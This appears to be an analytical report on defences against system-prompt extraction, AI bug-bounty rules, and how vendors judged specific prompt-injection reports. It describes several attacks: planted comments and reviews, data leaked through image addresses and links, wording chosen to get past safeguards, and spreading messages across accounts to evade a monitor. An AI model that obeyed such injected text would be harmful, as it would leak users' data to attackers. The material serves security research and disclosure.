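AdvGuard first runs a classifier on each message and blocks obvious attempts to extract the prompt. It then links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. Someone who keeps rewording the same request builds up a large group of linked messages, which is unlikely for someone asking about kettles, delivery and returns. If a group is unusually large and its messages unusually similar, a second classifier examines the pattern of links to try to distinguish an attack from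 harmless repetition, such as a user revising the same letter many times. If it detects an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

Nayan and colleagues placed AdvGuard between the four models and two automated attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent. LeakAgent learns by trial and error which messages extract private text. Exact recovery fell to 1% or less, and similarity in meaning fell to between 0.02 and 0.25. PromptKeeper did about as well in these tests, although Llama-3.1 had leaked heavily with it in LeakBench. The two studies used different models, attacks and scores, so they don't settle how good PromptKeeper is. AdvGuard has the practical advantage that it needs neither the system prompt nor the model's answers.

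AdvGuard starts comparing messages only when a group contains 30 of them, so an attacker who succeeds sooner has to get past only the first classifier. That classifier alone caught 69% of attack messages in one set of tests and at least 95% in another, so its effectiveness depends heavily on the attack. Most custom GPTs in the earlier surveys revealed their instructions after a single request. The classifier should catch such plain requests most easily, but a cleverly worded one might also need only one attempt.

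False alarms may be a bigger problem in a consumer app than the tests suggest. AdvGuard wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless messages in tests where one message in ten was an attack. Real customers probably attack much less often. If 10 of every 10,000 messages were attacks, a 3.4% error rate would flag about 340 harmless messages. Some of the customers who sent them would lose the rest of their session.

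Nayan and colleagues' attack programs could respond to AdvGuard's refusals, but they didn't spread their messages over several accounts, which would have kept the groups small. Nayan and colleagues argue that doing so would make an attack slower and more expensive, but they didn't test this, and free accounts might make such an attack cheap.

### Keeping secrets and permissions outside the model

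Zheng and colleagues conclude that prompt secrecy "is not achievable with current technology". This goes further than their evidence, since successful extractions from existing products don't rule out a defence that works. But none of the defences tested here guarantees secrecy, so a developer should assume that someone will eventually read the system prompt.

The developer can then limit what a leak reveals. In the invented shop, the assistant tracks parcels but doesn't need the key to the tracking service. The model can write a request containing only the parcel number, and the server that runs the tool can add the key. An attacker who extracts everything the model received will not find the key.

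The same applies to permissions. The system prompt can forbid the assistant to show one customer's orders to another, but an injection may override that instruction. If the order database checks which customer has logged in and returns only that customer's records, no wording can make the model reveal anyone else's. The table applies this approach to several things the shop might want to protect.

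| What the shop wants to protect | Where it can do so | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Key to the parcel-tracking service | On the server that runs the tracking tool | Someone can make the assistant send many tracking requests at the shop's expense |
| Other customers' orders | In the database, which checks who has logged in | Injected text can still request the victim's own orders |
| Prices the shop pays its suppliers | In a database the assistant can't query | The assistant can't help staff with these prices |
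| A customer's money | On a payment page where she has to confirm | She may approve a kettle that a planted review recommended |
| Wording of the system prompt | Only in the prompt or in defences around it | A competitor may extract and copy it |

Conversely, hiding the system prompt does not stop an attacker from misusing the assistant. A mail assistant with AREA might never reveal its instructions but still forward a user's messages to a stranger, because an attacker who can guess what the assistant can do doesn't need the system prompt. AdvGuard would probably miss such an attack, since it checks only what the user types, not the email that contains the injection.

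The wording of the prompt is the only item in the table that the shop can't move elsewhere, because the model needs those instructions to do its job. AREA or AdvGuard may be worth using if that wording is commercially valuable. An ordinary server check protects a key or a customer's orders more reliably, and works even after the whole prompt has leaked.

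## What bug-bounty rules accept and exclude

Microsoft and other large vendors pay for some prompt injections, mainly those that harm someone other than the attacker. Microsoft normally pays nothing for a leaked system prompt, which does little damage if the company keeps its keys and permission checks outside the model. Researchers have to work out what qualifies from each programme's written rules, and most AI companies have no rules that mention AI.

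### What 264 vendors put in writing

Piao and colleagues drew their sample of 264 vendors from nine categories of product lists kept by the market-research company Gartner, including generative AI apps, code assistants and model providers. They counted each company once. They looked for its reporting policy in security.txt files, on bounty platforms and through a search engine, then checked its own website. They left out businesses that only install a chatbot on their site, so the invented shop would not be in the sample.

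No reporting channel was found at 96 vendors (36%). Another 21 (8%) gave only a contact address, 16% ran a vulnerability disclosure programme and 40% ran a bounty. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data-science platforms.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Piao and colleagues searched those policies for AI terms and divided the relevant text into 422 passages. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 passages. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect (Cohen's kappa). One researcher then coded the rest.

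The policies contained 140 statements that a particular AI flaw was in or out of scope. The table shows the types of flaw that matter most for consumer assistants.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model's design or parameters) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
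| Information disclosure through unexpected behaviour | 7 | 2 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false answers presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The paper's counts are more reliable than its percentages, which vary from page to page. For example, the paper gives the acceptance rate for hallucination as both 14% and 17%, but the count is one in seven, which is 14%. The counts are also small. Ten of 14 mentions put prompt injection in scope, but those mentions come from at most 14 of the 264 vendors, so they don't show that 71% of AI companies would accept a prompt injection report. The paper has no separate row for prompt leakage.

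Vendors were most willing to accept flaws that they described by their result, such as access to another customer's data, and less consistent about flaws named after a technique, such as prompt injection. The same incident can fit both descriptions. If a planted review makes a shop's AI assistant reveal a customer's orders, the finder can report it as prompt injection or as unauthorised access to data. The second description is more likely to match something the vendor has promised to accept.

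Eight vendors excluded some AI flaws because the security impact was too small or hard to demonstrate, and seven because they regarded the behaviour as expected. Five objected that finders could not reproduce the problem reliably. Four accepted the risk because they considered it low, and two argued that they could not patch the flaw.

Only 33 bug-bounty programmes published rewards that applied to AI flaws. Twenty used the same price list for AI and conventional flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional flaws.

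Piao and colleagues also compared the rules with 320 public incidents involving these vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for about 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. The comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch because the incident database depends on news coverage and public submissions, so it is more likely to include an offensive chatbot answer than an unnoticed data theft.

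### A doubtful date

Piao and colleagues used archived policies and platform changelogs to trace when vendors began to mention AI. The earliest case was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor removed its AI product from the scope of its bounty. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, and at least 20 did in 2024.

According to the paper, Asana, which makes work-management software, accepted reports of prompt injection in 2020 (March in one passage, June in another). That year is hard to believe, because the rule appeared under the heading "Special note on prompt injection" and Willison did not propose that term until September 2022. Asana may have added the note later to a page it first published in 2020.

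Piao and colleagues use the date to argue that vendors responded to prompt injection much faster than to older AI attacks. Without Asana, the argument is weaker but still has support, because Google published rules on prompt injection in October 2023, 13 months after the term appeared, whereas vendors took about seven years after the first academic model extraction attack to accept reports of such attacks.

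### Three profiles

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors tell finders how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain which AI flaws they want and often supply examples or testing guides. Another 29, including Apple and Amazon, list AI products or flaws alongside their ordinary ones, with little explanation. The other eight do not treat AI problems as ordinary security reports but provide an unpaid channel for them, such as a form or a separate email address.

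The 115 "silent" vendors have a reporting channel but have written nothing about AI. They may still accept a report. Cursor, a coding assistant, had no AI rules but patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code on a user's machine. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added AI categories to their submission forms, so a finder can select one even if the vendor's policy never mentions AI.

The 103 "restrictive" vendors are the 96 with no reporting channel and the seven that explicitly reject AI reports. The label fits the seven better, since a young company without a security address may not have considered whether to accept AI reports, while Tripadvisor declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible. The profiles also don't match the earlier count, because the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that reject AI reports add up to 53, five more than the 48 whose policies reportedly mention AI risks.

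Piao and colleagues collected policy changes up to August 2025, and Google and OpenAI have both started new programmes since then.

### Google's rules on extracted prompts

Google (2023) published its first detailed criteria for AI flaws on 26 October 2023. A prompt injection was in scope if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account or assets. Injections into tools whose output informed decisions that directly affected victims were also in scope. Google excluded jailbreaks and false answers that users produced in their own sessions.

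The same criteria accepted reports of prompt extraction only if the extracted text contained sensitive information. In the invented shop, this rule would cover a prompt containing the key to the parcel-tracking service but not one that only told the assistant to be friendly. A finder could not know which kind of prompt it was until she had extracted it. She would then need to show that the key was real, because a model can generate a fake one.

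Google handled many of these reports through its programme for abuse risks. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defined an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google wrote in the rules that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features" and that these features need protections against misuse on a large scale. Piao and colleagues, who took their paper's title from the rules, suggest that Google and OpenAI are admitting that nobody can fix their AI products, at least not directly. That goes further than Google's statement, which was about product features generally.

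On 6 October 2025, Google moved AI reports into a dedicated programme with a single set of rules and rewards. It had previously paid more than $430,000 for AI-related issues (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*), compared with $11.8 million for flaws of all kinds in 2024 alone (TechRadar, *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*).

Google's new AI bug bounty programme pays if a prompt injection changes a victim's account or steals their data, but not merely because someone made Gemini follow an unwanted instruction. This distinction, based on the list of accepted attacks in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, explains most of the apparent conflict between press accounts. SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope, while TechRadar names prompt injection as one of the risks the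 programme focuses on.

Google's highest basic reward is $20,000, for reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Gemini or the AI features in Google Search. Reporting the same attack on a product in the next tier earns up to $15,000. Reporting an attack that steals sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either tier and up to $10,000 in other products. Bonuses for exceptional reports can raise the maximum to $30,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

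Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* explains that Google's programme covers only flaws to which interaction with a generative AI system is integral. Under this definition, the map keys that Rein found in a retailer's app traffic would not count as an AI flaw, because getting them did not require the assistant.

SecurityWeek lists no separate category for extracted prompts in the 2025 programme. A prompt that contained private data might still qualify as a leak of sensitive information, so the result would be much the same as under the 2023 rule. The list also includes enabling server-side features without authorisation. A finder who switched on an unreleased feature could therefore have a valid report, but one who only got the assistant to name the feature probably would not.

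Google directs complaints about harmful or false content to the feedback buttons inside its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn argue that the buttons record the model version and the user's context, which engineers need to diagnose the problem. This is a reasonable technical argument, but anyone who reports through the buttons gives up the chance of a reward.

### How Microsoft's rules changed

Microsoft opened a bounty for Bing's AI features on 12 October 2023. The list of eligible flaws, reproduced in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities*, included revealing Bing's prompts and internal workings, changing its behaviour through debug or feature flags, and getting around its chat-session limits. Liu's extraction of the Sydney rules eight months earlier would have fitted this list.

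The leak of the Sydney rules might still not have qualified for a reward. Microsoft paid only for flaws it rated "Important" or "Critical", and it had recently adopted a severity scale for AI. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* includes prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability but bases its severity on how sensitive the extracted data is. The rules contained no customer's data, so Microsoft could have rated the leak below "Important".

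Microsoft classifies injected instructions as a vulnerability only when they substantially change what the model does, for instance by making it perform a different task. The ability to insert text into a prompt does not qualify by itself. Microsoft rates an altered answer as more severe if other users see it or if it influences decisions about them, and treats it as out of scope if only the attacker sees it.

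The 2023 list and the classification therefore conflicted. Someone who bypassed Bing's session limits affected only their own session, yet the list made this eligible for a bounty. Microsoft removed the list on 26 November 2024 and referred researchers to the classification.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, the current rules for the consumer assistant, typically pays no bounty for attacks that leak all or part of the system prompt, or for prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. Microsoft promises to consider every submission case by case, so a leaked prompt that contained a working key could be an exception. Microsoft changed the out-of-scope section several times in 2025, but the revision history does not show when it added these two exclusions.

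Rewards for the AI categories have also changed. Microsoft classes prompt injection as "inference manipulation" and prompt extraction as "inferential information disclosure". The table gives the highest standard award in each case.

| Award | Bing, October 2023 | Copilot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest for any flaw | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Critical flaw in either AI category | $15,000 | $8,000 |
| Important flaw in either AI category | $6,000 | $4,000 |
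| Moderate flaw in either AI category | $0 | $1,000 |

Microsoft doubled its top award but cut the award for a critical flaw in the AI categories by almost half. The highest awards now go to conventional flaws, such as injecting code that Microsoft's systems then run. A finder can earn more by showing that a prompt injection has a conventional result. If a prompt injection in Copilot exposes a victim's mail, Microsoft may also treat it as ordinary information disclosure, which pays up to $12,000. The finder receives the highest award for which the report qualifies. An incomplete report earns a tenth of the full amount.

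Microsoft began paying for moderate-severity flaws in Copilot in February 2025. Its *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* explains that such flaws can still significantly affect security. The change helps researchers whose attacks need some cooperation from the victim, although Microsoft still excludes attacks that need extensive or unlikely actions.

Microsoft may also refuse a bounty for categories of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". This exclusion may matter more for prompt injection than those covering leaks and self-inflicted attacks. Nobody has a general fix for prompt injection, so a vendor could apply this description to almost any new example. The rules do not show how often Microsoft has refused a bounty on this ground.

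Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, had a separate bounty that ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026. Microsoft restricted it to participants in a live hacking event and used the same exclusions for leaked prompts and self-inflicted injections. It also excluded badly designed agents that customers had built.

### OpenAI's programme for agents

OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023, focusing on conventional flaws in accounts, payments, APIs and plug-ins. Fortune (2023) reported that it did not cover incorrect or malicious content. Two years later, Piao and colleagues still listed OpenAI among the vendors that send reports of AI problems to an unpaid channel.

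OpenAI (2026) opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, on 25 March 2026. It covers attacks in which a third party's text takes control of a victim's agent and makes it leak the victim's sensitive information or perform a harmful action. This makes prompt injection against agents such as ChatGPT Agent eligible for a reward, but the announcement gives no amounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that OpenAI had rewarded 409 flaws since 2023. Those rewards came through the older programme and do not show what an injection would earn.

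The attack must work at least 50% of the time. This lets triage staff reproduce it and engineers retest it after a fix. But an attack that works less often can still be dangerous. If an injected email works 30% of the time and the attacker sends five, there is about an 83% chance that at least one succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent.

Finders also need many runs to show that an attack meets the threshold. An attack with a true success rate of 40% is ineligible, but it has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten runs and so appearing eligible. OpenAI's announcement does not specify a number of runs.

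OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out of its public programme but sometimes pays for them in private campaigns. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that made GPT-5 answer all ten test questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI can evidently assess and reward jailbreaks when it has defined the forbidden answers in advance. It probably declines to accept them all year round more because of the number of minor reports it would receive than because they are hard to assess.

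The rules are less clear about leaked prompts. The Safety Bug Bounty covers answers that return proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and flaws that expose other OpenAI proprietary information. A system prompt written by OpenAI might fall into the second category, though the announcement does not mention system prompts. A custom GPT's instructions belong to the person who built it, so they fit that category less well.

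| Programme | Injection that harms another user | Jailbreak | Leaked system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI programme | Accepted if it changes her account or takes her data | Excluded | No separate category in SecurityWeek's list |
| Microsoft's Copilot bounty | Accepted if Microsoft rates it at least moderate | Excluded as a content issue | Typically no award |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted against agents if it works at least half the time | Excluded, apart from private campaigns | Possibly accepted as proprietary information |

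### Anthropic, Meta and consumer apps

Anthropic is more open to reports about a model's behaviour. In the policies that Piao and colleagues examined in 2025, it sought reports on safety problems in its assistant Claude and had expanded its bounty to cover attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. Anthropic hopes to improve those safeguards through repeated testing, so it can learn from a jailbreak even if it can't fix the flaw with a single patch.

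Meta also invited reports of AI flaws in 2025 but rejected problems that finders could not reproduce consistently. Its published reasons for reducing a payment include that a flaw gives only limited internal access, or that the exposed material could already be scraped.

Travel companies' rules differ widely. Priceline reviews AI reports case by case and pays if someone could exploit the flaw "in a meaningful way". Skyscanner provides an example query for testing its assistant for bias, but considers some odd answers acceptable for a language model. Tripadvisor rejects reports of any attack on its AI systems. A finder who showed that the same injection caused real harm in all three apps could expect a reward from Priceline or Skyscanner, but not from Tripadvisor.

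Other consumer companies exclude their assistants too. The shopping site Skroutz puts its chatbot out of scope. The digital bank Nubank excludes applications built on language models, but describes the exclusion as temporary. Piao and colleagues also list Otter as restrictive. If this is the maker of Otter.ai, the meeting assistant that listed its internal functions for QAwerk's tester, then anyone who found a flaw in it had either no official channel for reporting it or one that refused AI reports.

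Smaller companies should be careful about copying the large vendors' exclusions. Microsoft excludes injections that affect only the attacker, which makes sense for a general assistant because a person who manipulates his own Copilot usually gains little. But a customer might get a shop's assistant to give him a refund he isn't owed. Microsoft's wording would exclude this attack because it harms no other user, even though the shop loses money. A shop could instead exclude only injections that harm neither another person nor the business.

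### Whether a leaked prompt is a vulnerability

OWASP advises developers never to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. It considers the real flaw to be whatever made disclosing the prompt dangerous. That could be a key that a shop put in the prompt, or a missing database check that left the prompt as the only thing stopping one customer from seeing another's orders.

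This is good design advice, but it doesn't settle how a vendor should treat a report. Developers do put keys in prompts, and a finder who extracts one may be the first to tell them. The vendor needs that report even though it should never have put the key there.

A vendor also has to consider how many reports it would attract by paying for every leak. If finders had separately reported every leak in Yang and colleagues' survey, triage staff would have read about 63 reports for each one containing an access secret. Finders can automate extraction, so such reports would take little effort to produce.

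On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty because of a sharp rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). The pause applies to flaws in software such as the programming language Go, not to reports about Gemini. Reports of leaked prompts would pose a slightly different problem, because many would be genuine but unimportant.

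People who regard a prompt leak as a vulnerability often point to intellectual property, because a competitor who obtains a well-designed prompt can copy an application without doing the work. Many vendors already pay bounties to protect their own property, so they can't dismiss this argument by claiming that bounties protect only users. Piao and colleagues found that nine of ten mentions put model extraction in scope, and Expert Insights reports that Google pays up to $5,000 for model theft.

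Still, two differences between prompts and models justify treating them differently. Companies spend far more on training a large model than on writing instructions for it. They can also keep a model's parameters on a server and never send them to users, whereas the model has to process the prompt in every conversation and can repeat it in any answer. There is also little evidence of actual copying, since Wei and Xue found very few custom GPTs with nearly identical instructions.

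The intellectual-property argument is stronger on a platform where outsiders publish their own assistants. The prompt may be most of what a developer there has made, and the platform controls the model that leaks it. Alibaba and Baidu treated such leaks as vulnerabilities, which seems reasonable if they had led developers to expect secrecy. Microsoft has less reason to reward someone for extracting the prompt it wrote for Copilot, because it bears any commercial loss itself and has already decided not to pay for such reports.

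The other argument for treating leaks as vulnerabilities is that a leaked prompt helps attackers plan, as in the Windsurf case. But that attack also needed a poorly protected tool, and even without the prompt, an attacker may be able to guess a tool's details or find them in the app's code.

Vendors could test whether a leaked prompt helps attackers by measuring what Li and colleagues call adversarial utility. If an attack succeeded clearly more often with the leaked prompt than without it, the vendor would have a reason to treat the leak as part of a security flaw. The Google, Microsoft and OpenAI rules described here do not include such a comparison.

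Finders usually have to demonstrate a complete attack. Someone who learns a hidden parameter's name from an assistant, as Varonis did with Copilot, has a much stronger report once a link using it exposes a test account's data. This saves vendors from paying for harmless findings, but it also gives finders a reason to keep probing a live system after finding the first weakness. A finder who stops there, perhaps because the next step might touch a real customer's records, may earn nothing for information that an attacker could use.

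Google's 2023 rule handles most of these difficulties better than a general exclusion. Under it, Google pays for leaks that expose something sensitive, but not for the hundreds that reveal only how an assistant should behave towards users. A vendor could improve the rule by listing the kinds of content that count as sensitive, such as working credentials, personal data and private documents, and by accepting leaked tool details when the finder can show that those details make another attack more successful. An unpaid reporting form would be enough for the remaining leaks, which the vendor may want to know about but not pay for.

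## How individual reports were judged and paid

A programme's rules limit what finders may report, but staff still have to judge each case. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, from late 2024, covers the first year, in which Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid just over $50,000. About one report in six, or roughly 24, led a product team to make a change. The rate was similar across Google's bounty programmes as a whole, so the AI reports do not seem to have been unusually poor, but they were harder to check.

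### Whether staff can reproduce the flaw

Google sometimes couldn't reproduce an AI flaw even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. Closely related models can respond differently to the same text, and retuning a model can make a flaw disappear and come back. Answers also vary from run to run, so when staff fail to reproduce an attack, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the finder did, or the attack works only once in a hundred tries.

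If the finder reports how often an attack worked, it helps staff decide when to stop trying to reproduce it. For an attack that works 1% of the time, they would need 299 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. They would need 29 attempts if it works 10% of the time, and six if it works 40% of the time.

Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Adversa's encrypted-page attack on Grok worked in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts. The failures came from decryption errors, not from Grok blocking the prompt, so an attacker who made the decryption more reliable might succeed more often. If exactly eight of 20 attempts succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%, a range that includes OpenAI's 50% threshold. With 15 successes, the bottom of the range would be just above that threshold.

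A good report on an AI flaw gives staff enough detail to rebuild the test:

- the time of each attempt and the conversation identifier, a code the app assigns to each chat, which may let the vendor find its own log of what the model received
- the app version, the model, the type of account, and whether memory, web search and connected accounts were on
- the injected text, where the finder placed it, and what the user asked
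- the number of attempts, including failures, with a new conversation for each
- the result of the same question without the injected text
- evidence from outside the chat, such as a server log showing that the data arrived

In 2024, xAI closed Embrace The Red's reports about Grok as "Informational". Embrace The Red had found that Grok's answers could include images from outside servers. An injection could put a user's chat history into an image's address, and the X app on an iPhone would send that history to the outside server when it loaded the image. xAI first replied that it could not reproduce the leak. Grok's web version did not have the flaw, so xAI would not have seen the leak if it tested there, but it is not known where xAI tested.

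The original demonstration stopped working a few weeks later. The researcher found a way around the change, and three consenting Grok users reproduced the new version on the first try. xAI closed the report anyway because it saw no practical impact. The researcher answered that leaking people's messages and IP addresses was plainly a vulnerability, and that only its severity was debatable.

One or two days after he published, xAI seems to have changed Grok so that the first image address no longer contained the chat history or username. Grok still loaded images from outside servers, and xAI's separate iPhone app, released in January 2025, had the same leak. The late change weakens xAI's claim that the leak had no practical impact, though xAI may have been responding mainly to the publicity.

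### Whether the output is real

A triager can reproduce an assistant's answer and still not know whether it is true. In *System prompt exfiltration of Perplexity AI agent via Tool Abuse*, for example, the finder got the assistant of Perplexity, an AI search company, to describe its tools and their parameters. The assistant also printed a system file that lists user accounts, from the sandbox where it runs code.

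Bugcrowd, which manages Perplexity's vulnerability disclosure programme, replied that this was intended behaviour and that only escapes from the sandbox counted. According to *System prompt exfiltration of Perplexity AI agent via Tool Abuse*, the finder objected that the flaw was the lack of safeguards around the tools, whether or not anything escaped, but Bugcrowd kept its decision. On the published evidence, Bugcrowd was right, because an account list from an isolated sandbox normally describes only that sandbox, and the finder did not show that the sandbox contained anyone else's files or credentials.

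A few weeks later, the finder extracted what appeared to be Perplexity's system prompt. The chat cut the text short, so the finder had the assistant write it to a file. The published version has gaps marked with notes in square brackets, including one that all 18,247 characters have been "assembled and verified", which a developer is unlikely to have written in a system prompt. The assistant may have summarised or invented part of the text, or the finder may have shortened it for publication. The text also correctly names the finder's city, which the model probably took from its input, but this does not show that the rest is authentic. The finder does not mention reporting this extraction, so Bugcrowd's decision applies only to the tools.

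### Whose data the flaw exposes

Meta paid $10,000 for a flaw in its Meta AI app that exposed other people's prompts and answers but did not involve prompt injection. Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025) explains how the researcher Sandeep Hodkasia found it. Users of the app can edit a prompt to get a new answer, and Meta's servers gave each edited prompt a number. Hodkasia watched the app's network traffic, changed the number in a request and received another person's prompt and its answer, because the servers did not check whether he was entitled to see them.

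The numbers were easy to guess, so an attacker could have collected many conversations automatically. Hodkasia reported the flaw on 26 December 2024 and Meta fixed it on 24 January 2025. Meta accepted the finding and told TechCrunch that it had found no evidence of abuse.

The Meta AI report is easy to judge because the same request always returns the same record. The record comes from a database, so it can't be a model's hallucination. It belongs to another person, who did nothing to cause the leak. One permission check on the server fixes the flaw. Prompt injection reports rarely have all these advantages. Google gives the lack of a clear victim as one reason for excluding jailbreaks.

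### What the victim has to do

YouTube Studio, the site where creators manage their videos, has an assistant called Ask Studio that can summarise viewers' comments. In *Leaking YouTube Creators Private Videos*, javoriuski (2026) describes posting a comment that impersonated YouTube staff and gave the assistant an instruction. Ask Studio then placed a false official notice at the top of its summary. A creator could trigger this by clicking one of YouTube's suggested questions. An attacker could also post a harmless comment and edit it later, since YouTube doesn't notify the creator of edits.

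By this account, Google replied that the attack required social engineering and was not a security bug. javoriuski answered that social engineering means winning the victim's trust, whereas in this attack the creator trusts only Google's assistant and never has to see the comment. javoriuski then had Ask Studio build a link containing the title of a video on the channel. When the creator clicked the link, it sent the title to javoriuski's server. Google rejected the report again.

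The finder's answer is convincing for the false notice but less so for the theft, because the creator still has to follow a link to an unfamiliar site. The demonstration also proves less than the account's title suggests. Ask Studio can see private videos, but the finder does not say whether the leaked video title belonged to one, and no video left YouTube. Using a test channel with only private videos would have settled whether the title was private. Google's reasoning is known only from the finder's account, so Google may have had other objections.

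Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking software Jira and the document system Confluence, accepted a report about its assistant Rovo even though the victim had to click a link. As in Reprompt, the link contained the prompt, which instructed Rovo to find a secret and request an image from an outside server, with the secret in the image's address.

*One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, the public record by loacker, includes steps to reproduce the attack and mentions a video of a private key leaving a Confluence page. It classifies the flaw by its result, disclosure of sensitive information. Bugcrowd gave it priority P2, the second-highest of five levels, and Atlassian paid $6,000. Atlassian's summary calls it an information disclosure vulnerability and gives no further reasoning. The finder had nothing to contest and later confirmed that the fix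 worked.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), a fuller account of the same flaw, makes the attack sound easier than the Bugcrowd record does. Varonis found that Rovo usually disclosed sensitive information with little or no persuasion. loacker writes that the prompt deliberately used indirect wording to get past the model's safeguards. The example in the report also told Rovo to make every request twice, a trick from Reprompt that Varonis later found unnecessary.

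Google fixed the Gemini calendar flaw, which also depended on an action by the victim, so the need for a click can't by itself explain why it rejected the YouTube report. The strength of the evidence may explain more. In the Rovo case, one click by the victim directly exposed a working secret, while the YouTube creator had to use the assistant and then click a link, and the attacker obtained a title.

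### Whether the flaw is known and can be fixed

Bounty programmes normally pay only the first person to report a flaw. Google finds this rule hard to apply to jailbreaks, because staff can't easily tell whether two prompts exploit the same weakness and there may be infinitely many possible prompts. Prompt injections raise the same difficulty. Two planted reviews with different wording are probably duplicates if one change to the invented shop's basket tool would stop both. It is less clear how to treat two attacks that enter by different routes but leave by the same one.

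The Hacker News (2026) describes how the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in a file, then had a user upload it and ask Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, added what it found to a web address on the attacker's server, and opened that address without asking for approval. According to PromptArmor, turning off web search did not prevent this because Rovo opened the address with a separate tool.

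PromptArmor reported the attack on 23 May 2026, more than six months after loacker's report and before Atlassian had fixed the link. It received a case number two days later. By its account, it wrote again on 4 June and 29 July and heard nothing more, so it published on 5 August. Atlassian may have considered the report a duplicate, but there is no public evidence of that.

The two reports called for different fixes. On 8 July Atlassian stopped links from running a prompt automatically, which blocked loacker's method of injecting one. PromptArmor placed the root cause at the point where data left, because nothing there checked whether Rovo had constructed the address itself. Such a check could have stopped both attacks. The Hacker News could not establish whether the July fix also affected uploaded files.

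The six reports had the following outcomes.

| Report | What the finder obtained | What the victim had to do | Decision | Who confirms the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Other people's prompts and answers | Nothing | $10,000 | Finder for the award, Meta for the fix |
| Rovo, by link | Private key | Click a link | $6,000, P2 | Bugcrowd's record, with a summary by Atlassian |
| Rovo, by file | Tickets and pages | Upload a file and ask about tickets | None known | PromptArmor only |
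| Grok on iPhone | Chat history, name, IP address | Ask about an image or post | Closed as "Informational" | Finder only |
| YouTube | Title of a video | Ask about comments, then click a link | Rejected | Finder only |
| Perplexity | Tool details and a sandbox file | No victim | Rejected as intended behaviour | Finder only |

The decision to close the Grok report is the hardest to reconcile with the others. As with Rovo, the data left inside an image address, and the victim only had to ask about a post. A stolen company key can do more damage than a leaked chat, which would justify paying less for the Grok report but not closing it. The difference probably has more to do with the vendors than with the flaws. Each company also sets its own award amounts, so the two awards do not show that Meta's flaw was worse than Atlassian's.

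### How CVSS turns the answers into a number

Bugcrowd's priorities are broad levels, while CVSS calculates a score from eight base metrics. For example, Microsoft gave a score of 8.8 to CoSnitch, the Copilot flaw that involved the autorun parameter. The published description matches these values in CVSS 3.1.

| Base metric | Value for CoSnitch | Number used |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (how the attacker reaches the target) | Over a network | 0.85 |
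| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Required | 0.62 |
| Scope (whether the harm crosses into a separately controlled system) | Unchanged | Selects the formula |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of availability | High | 0.56 |

"Scope" has a different meaning here from the scope of a bounty programme. With scope unchanged, the calculation has two parts:

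exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

The impact and exploitability sub-scores add up to 8.71, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8. If the victim didn't have to click anything, the user-interaction figure would rise from 0.62 to 0.85 and the score to 9.8. Requiring a click lowers the score by one point, but the flaw is still rated "high".

The impact values matter more here. If Microsoft had counted only data theft, the score would have been 6.5, or "medium". Rating the loss of integrity as high is defensible, since an attacker could plant false information in Copilot's memory. It is harder to see why the flaw would make Copilot unavailable.

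CVSS has no metric for the share of attempts that succeed. The closest is attack complexity, which staff set to "high" if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. They might choose "high" for an injection that works in three runs out of ten, and the CoSnitch score would then fall to 7.5. But an attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly, so assessors could reasonably disagree about the rating.

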